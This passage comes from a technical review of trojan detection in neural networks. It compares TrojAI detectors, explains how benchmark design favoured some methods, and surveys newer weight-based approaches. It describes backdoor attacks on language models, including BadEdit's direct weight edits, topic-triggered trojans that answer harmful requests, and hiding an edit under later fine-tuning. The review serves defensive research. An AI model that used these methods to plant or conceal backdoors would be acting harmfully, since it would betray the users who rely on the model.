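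Better detectors were also less sensitive to the source data. In Round 13, the background images did not affect Purdue's entries, but they did affect SRI's and ICSI's weaker entries. The weaker detectors were about three times as sensitive across all traits.

Training settings affected detection in most rounds, but not always in the same direction. In Round 4, detectors had more trouble with models that had fewer training epochs and lower accuracy. In Round 10 they had more trouble with models trained for longer, and in Round 11 with more accurate models. Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about one Round 4 result. They write in their discussion that trojans were harder to detect when more of the training data contained the trigger, but in their conclusion that such trojans were easier to detect. A buyer therefore can't use these results to predict which models a detector will get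 wrong.

The individual figures are also less certain than their error bars suggest. In Round 10, NIST pooled about 10,000 answers, but these came from 70 detectors run on the same 144 models. If a few odd models shared a trait, all 70 detectors could fail on them and make the trait look important. The models also cover a tiny fraction of the possible configurations. Round 4's settings allowed about 900 million combinations, and NIST had around 300 models. The very low figure for phrases in named-entity models is worth taking seriously, but the small differences between figures are not.

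The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for causes with Tetrad, a program that infers possible causal links from observational data. In Round 4, trojaned models with two triggers were easier to detect than those with one, which agrees with NIST's finding that Purdue's entries struggled with single triggers. Tetrad also linked adversarial training to detection in Rounds 4 and 6, whereas NIST's trees showed no such effect in Round 6. In Round 4, models were easiest to detect at the middle level of adversarial training and harder at both the lowest and highest levels, which makes a simple causal effect less likely.

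### Sensitivity to a detector's own settings

Refitting a detector means choosing its settings again, and NIST tested how much those choices matter. It took one high-scoring entry from ICSI and one from Purdue, changed one training setting at a time, and retrained each detector for 128 values of each setting. It then ran every version on 119 models. The attack names, dates and detector scores match the PDF malware round, although Reese and colleagues describe the 119 models as object-detection models.

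| Detector | Setting varied | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| ICSI | Number of features considered at each split | 21% |
| ICSI | Learning rate | 10% |
| ICSI | Number of trees | 6% |
| ICSI | Maximum tree depth | 5% |
| ICSI | Minimum models needed to split a branch | 1% |
| ICSI | Minimum models at the end of a branch | 1% |
| Purdue | Learning rate | 9% |
| Purdue | Maximum tree depth | 7% |
| Purdue | Number of trees | 7% |
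| Purdue | Noise added when computing Jacobians | 7% |
| Purdue | Number of samples for the Jacobians | 7% |

NIST drew the values for each setting from ranges the developers had suggested, so they should have been reasonable. But ICSI's detector got about one answer in five wrong when NIST varied the number of features, compared with one in a hundred when it varied the least sensitive settings. A buyer who refits the detector would need enough labelled models to tune the number of features as well as train the classifier.

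Purdue's detector was steadier. For each Jacobian setting that was varied, the 128 versions gave exactly 1,024 wrong answers in total, or eight per version. The detector probably misclassified the same eight models every time, regardless of these settings. If so, its errors came from the models themselves or from the features it used.

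## Benchmark features that favoured particular methods

The organisers of a trojan detection contest decide how the networks are trained, how varied they are, how many come with labels, and what the trojans look like. Each of these choices helped some methods more than others.

### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Organisers can make a trojaned network by training it from random weights on poisoned data, or by fine-tuning a trained public model on that data. Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning from one source model made detection significantly easier, because a detector could check a network's differences from the source model for anything odd. Networks fine-tuned from the same model end up with similar weights, whereas those trained from scratch end up in separate "basins", regions of weight space where the training loss is low.

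Suppose a trojan raises one weight by 0.02, and that weight is otherwise normally distributed across models. If the models are fine-tuned copies and the weight's standard deviation is 0.01, that weight alone detects the trojan with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC falls to 0.52 if the models are trained from scratch and the standard deviation is 0.3.

TrojAI's organisers trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly to make the task harder. Object detectors were among the first models they built from public ones. They built every language model from a public one because training from scratch would have cost too much. Huster and colleagues, who studied Rounds 9 to 16, describe the image and text models as fine-tuned. Both accounts can be correct if the image classifiers trained from scratch are mainly from the earlier rounds.

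Linear weight classification benefits most from a common source because it compares weights by position. Leaving out the reference subtraction lowered its AUC only modestly, but this understates the benefit because the models in that test still came from a common source, so their hidden units lined up. On two of the four kinds of network at NeurIPS 2022, which had no common source, the method did little better than guessing until Huster and colleagues sorted the weights.

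Weight analysis can work on models that don't come from a shared source. It worked almost perfectly on the July 2023 game-playing agents, which started from random weights. Exness relied heavily on it at NeurIPS 2022.

Reese and colleagues add that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. The leaderboards don't show this in absolute terms, since the best inversion entries did at least as well on the later, fine-tuned object detectors as on the image classifiers of 2020 and early 2021. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with weight analysis, because inversion never uses a reference model and so is unaffected when there isn't one.

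### Object detectors in Rounds 10 and 13

TrojAI's two object-detection rounds, held six months apart, show what happened when the organisers made the models more varied:

| | Round 10, August 2022 | Round 13, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 2 | 3 |
| Image datasets | 1 | Several |
| Training models per architecture | 72 | About 40 |
| Linear weight classification, AUC | 0.96 | 0.52 |
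| ICSI's better entries, average AUC | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Purdue's trigger inversion, AUC | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Teams meeting NIST's standard | 10 | 1 |
| Detectors meeting NIST's standard | 70 | 10 |

In Round 13, all ten detectors that met NIST's usual standard (an AUC of at least 0.85 and a loss below 0.5) came from the Purdue–Rutgers team. ICSI's best entry scored 0.75.

In the report by Reese and colleagues, the Purdue team that built ODSCAN argues that Round 10 favoured meta-classifiers because it used only two architectures and one dataset. A meta-classifier has to separate the effect of a trojan from all the other differences between models, and there are few of these when every model does the same task on the same pictures. ODSCAN searches each model separately, so variety among models affects it much less.

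However, several things changed at once. Round 13's test models also differed from its training models, and Huster and colleagues had fewer training models per architecture than their classifier generally needs.

Their results from Round 15 help to separate these explanations. That round had three architectures and 120 training models, almost the same as Round 13, yet linear weight classification scored 0.97. The number of architectures and the shortage of training models are therefore unlikely to explain the fall to 0.52 by themselves, although Round 15 used question-answering models, which may be easier to classify. The variety of datasets and the mismatch between training and test models are more likely causes.

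Huster and colleagues could not have detected the mismatch during tuning, because the models they held out for it resembled the other training models and not the test models. The version without reference subtraction was barely more accurate than the base method, but its loss was 0.71, compared with 1.14 for the base method, because it was less confident.

ICSI's statistics held up better than the raw weights, but it isn't clear why. Being independent of the order of the hidden units doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, since sorted weights are too and scored only 0.53.

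In its analysis of Round 13, NIST found that the weaker detectors depended closely on the image dataset and the trigger's traits. ICSI's entries were sensitive to whether the images came from the datasets labelled GTA5 and PCB, apparently video game scenes and pictures of circuit boards. They were also sensitive to triggers that were grey, had few sides, covered a small area or appeared more than once in an image. SRI's entries were especially sensitive to the PCB images, and were steadier when the trigger had a texture. NIST found almost no sensitivity to trigger traits in Purdue's entries.

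A trigger's colour affects even a detector that doesn't use images, because the trigger affects how training changes the weights, and a classifier learns only the changes present in its labelled models. Weight analysis doesn't require its developer to guess the trigger's form, but it does require training models whose trojans change the weights in ways similar to those in the test models.

### The number of labelled models

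A large labelled training set helps every method that learns the difference between clean and trojaned models. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) lists 1,000, 1,104 and 1,008 models for TrojAI's first three rounds. The organisers later cut the numbers deliberately because they wanted general detectors that a user could calibrate to a new kind of model from a single example. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers sometimes supplied only one clean and one trojaned model.

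Two labelled models are useless for choosing which weights to examine. Unless a weight is identical in both, it is higher in one than in the other, so almost every weight separates the two models perfectly. With *n* models of each kind, the chance that a weight unrelated to the trojan separates them perfectly is

2 / C(2*n*, *n*),

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* models out of 2*n*. In a network with 10 million such weights, the expected numbers are:

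| Clean models | Trojaned models | Weights that separate them perfectly by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 million |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 million |
| 6 | 6 | About 21,600 |
| 10 | 10 | About 108 |
| 25 | 25 | Almost certainly none |

TrojAI's language-model rounds came with 11 or 12 labelled models. With six clean and six trojaned models, about 15 million of the 7 billion weights in each model would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. Linear weight classification keeps only 1,000 weights, so it would have almost no way to distinguish the weights that carry a real signal from these chance matches.

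The number of training models needed also depends on how strong the signal is. Huster and colleagues reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models after sorting the weights, but their networks were tiny and all did the same task, classifying images of clothing.

Teams adapted to the shortage in different ways. SRI's TABDet learned from three text tasks at once. In the April 2024 language-model round, BAIT and SRI's memorization score got perfect results without a trained classifier.

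The October 2024 round offered about as few labelled models as the other round, and every detector submitted to it had an AUC below 0.6. A shortage of labels therefore can't explain why their results differed. Methods that require few labels still work only if the trojans have the traits those methods detect.

### Network size

Several of the rounds where weight analysis did best used small networks, such as malware detectors and game-playing agents. ICSI applied its detector to networks of different sizes, keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed, and found that detection accuracy fell as the networks grew.

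Reese and colleagues suggest that a trojan can be harder to detect in a larger network because many small weight changes can add up to a strong response to the trigger, whereas a small network needs larger changes to individual weights. They also argue that spare capacity matters more than size alone. If a network needs all its weights for its main task, a trojan is more likely to disturb something noticeable.

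But they advise caution about ICSI's result. A detector can extract more features from a larger network, and more features require more training models to avoid overfitting. The architectures may also differ in ways unrelated to size. For example, trojans may leave clearer signs in networks like ResNet than in networks like VGG, another image architecture.

The need for more training models may explain much of this. Suppose a trojan has to raise the target's score by 10, each changed weight adds its full change to that score, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 across clean models. If the trojan uses 10 weights, each must change by 1, which is 100 standard deviations. If it uses 10,000 weights, each must change by only 0.001, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting the trojan from one of those weights alone would give an AUC of 0.53.

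But a detector that added up the right 10,000 weights would still measure a total change of 10. If the weights vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is only 1, so the trojan would be as obvious as a shift of ten standard deviations in a single weight. The trojan is hidden mainly because a detector trained on few labelled models can't learn which weights to add up.

Other evidence on model size is mixed. In Round 9's question-answering task, Huster and colleagues did better on the text models Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa, which they also attribute to spare capacity. They propose that developers avoid models much larger than a task requires, so any poisoning is easier to see, but they have not tested the idea.

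NIST's results for detectors of all kinds don't show a consistent effect:

| Round and models | Measure of size | Correct on smaller networks | Correct on larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, PDF malware | Number of layers | 90% | 83% |
| 17, Android malware | Number of layers | 87% | 95% |
| 17, Android malware | Width of the third fully connected layer | 91% | 88% |
| 22, Windows malware | Filter size | 53% | 57% |
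| 24, game-playing agents | Depth | 95% | 84% |
| 24, game-playing agents | Width | 85% | 94% |

Larger networks were harder to classify on three of these measures and easier on the other three. Sizes varied little within a round, so the table is weak evidence about differences in size as large as that between a malware detector and a language model. Small networks weren't always easy to classify either. ICSI's statistics scored only 0.72 on the network-malware detectors of Round 18.

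Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues achieved a perfect score on language-model adapters, whose base models were far larger than most networks in TrojAI. This is the strongest evidence that size is not decisive. A shared source and plenty of labels can apparently make up for a model's size.

### Triggers and targets of a known form

Trigger inversion depends less on labelled models, but its developers have to decide what to search for. TrojAI's entrants knew a good deal about this. According to *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Round 1 used polygon patches that affected all of a network's five classes. Rounds 2 and 3 added colour filters, used 5 to 25 classes, and had triggers that affected one, two or all of them. Teams wrote much of this into their searches:

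| Method | What it assumes | Trojans outside the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse and K-Arm's patch search | A small pattern with a consistent effect | Colour filters over the whole image |
| TopoTrigger | One compact patch | Several scattered marks |
| SRI's Trinity code | A polygon patch or a colour filter | Any other transformation |
| ODSCAN | A polygon patch near an object | A trigger elsewhere in the scene |
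| PICCOLO and DBS | A short list of possible target classes | A chatbot with any text as its target |
| BAIT | A fixed target text | Harmful replies that vary with the request |

When a benchmark dropped one of these features, teams usually had to change their method. Colour filters needed a separate search, and DBS did poorly once the target could be any text. Inversion's steady scores across rounds therefore reflect a lot of redesign as well as the strength of the basic idea.

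BAIT makes an assumption about the target instead of the trigger, and TrojAI's April 2024 models satisfied it. The Purdue team also trojaned models itself, mostly with targets from the 2023 NeurIPS trojan track that were the same length as TrojAI's, 5 to 20 words. The test models therefore varied in architecture and training data, but nearly all had the kind of target that BAIT looks for.

Some newer trojans have no fixed trigger text. Reese and colleagues describe work by Grimes and colleagues, who edited language models so that a topic such as computer science activates the trojan. The trojan's behaviour can be as general as answering harmful requests. A search for a particular string might find one that mentions the topic, but many otherwise unrelated strings would work equally well. Searching can also be harder when several triggers lead to the same target, or when the trigger looks like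 ordinary data.

The number of classes a trigger affects may matter to every kind of detector, not just inversion. The team from Indiana University Bloomington argues that detectability depends on the distance between the model's ordinary task and its task with the trojan. It measures this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let *q* be the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger works, and let β be how often triggered versions of these inputs occur relative to the originals. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, the team's formulas give a distance of

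β*q* / (1 + β*q*).

With β = 0.1, a trigger that works on every input gives a distance of 0.091. A trigger that works on only one of 20 equally common classes has *q* = 0.05 and gives a distance of 0.005. By this measure, the trojans in Round 1 were more conspicuous than many of those in Rounds 2 and 3. The formula describes an ideal trojan that leaves behaviour on all other inputs unchanged. Real trojans often have side effects, which can make them easier to detect.

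*DISTIL* (2025) was designed to reduce the assumptions in image inversion. It searches for triggers with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps, and uses the suspect classifier to guide each step. According to *DISTIL*, earlier methods applied to TrojAI models often recovered patterns that looked like adversarial noise, while its own patterns closely matched the real triggers. It reports up to 7.1% higher accuracy than other methods on the public benchmark BackdoorBench and a 9.4% improvement on object detectors.

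The method can still find only triggers that the diffusion model can produce. This is a much weaker restriction than requiring the trigger to be a polygon, but the method could miss a trigger that looks like noise to a person.

### Models fine-tuned from public sources in practice

A benchmark feature that favours one method may still be realistic. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* notes that sites such as Hugging Face and Ollama offer thousands of fine-tuned models for download. TrojAI's threat model included an attacker who downloads a public model from Hugging Face, fine-tunes it to add a trojan, and re-uploads it under a similar name. Someone who downloads such a model can often obtain the original and compare the two.

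Reese and colleagues describe training from scratch as both a harder and a more realistic test. For language models, starting from a shared model seems more realistic, since few organisations can afford to train one from scratch. The advantage that weight analysis gets from a shared starting model should therefore often carry over to real use.

The need for labelled models is a bigger obstacle, but adapters take little compute to train, so a defender could produce hundreds for a popular base model. The adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested covered instruction following, reasoning, question answering, code and classification, so their detector was not just recognising one kind of task. The defender would still have to guess how an attacker would plant the trojan.

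Poisoned fine-tuning was the standard method in the contests, but attackers can use others. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which changes a language model's weights directly. It treats part of a layer as a lookup table that maps patterns of activations (keys) to the model's responses (values), and changes the value stored for the trigger. Using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions, the attack often had a success rate near 100% on models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters.

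Anyone who has the source model should be able to spot such an edit easily, because it affects few weight matrices and concentrates the change in a few directions. But a classifier trained only on models fine-tuned on poisoned data may not recognise it. The attacker could also do ordinary fine-tuning after the edit, which would hide it among thousands of harmless changes. BadEdit uses rare words as triggers partly so that later fine-tuning won't overwrite the trojan.

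Repeated fine-tuning also causes problems when nobody is trying to conceal anything. If three developers have modified a model in turn, its difference from the public original combines all their changes. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) examines this situation with a detector called MIST, which records how the singular values of a model's weights change during clean fine-tuning and looks for updates that don't fit the pattern. The experiments include a case with an extra round of clean fine-tuning between the original model and the one under test. The method is better suited to an organisation that follows its own model through successive updates than to a buyer who sees only the final version.

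Another approach uses the source model but no labelled trojans. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a language model's weights and monitors how strongly each prompt activates them. The defender records the range of activations on ordinary conversations, then flags prompts that fall outside it. The method caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

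These results cover models trojaned through adapters, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they don't depend on a single way of planting the trojan. However, the method detects when a trigger is used and doesn't classify the model in advance. A buyer could use it to block an attack but not to decide whether to accept a model on delivery.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies comparisons between models and their sources to trojan detection, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that the trigger itself can be read from the changed weights. If that proves reliable, weight analysis could give a buyer a trigger to test, which has so far been the main advantage of inversion.
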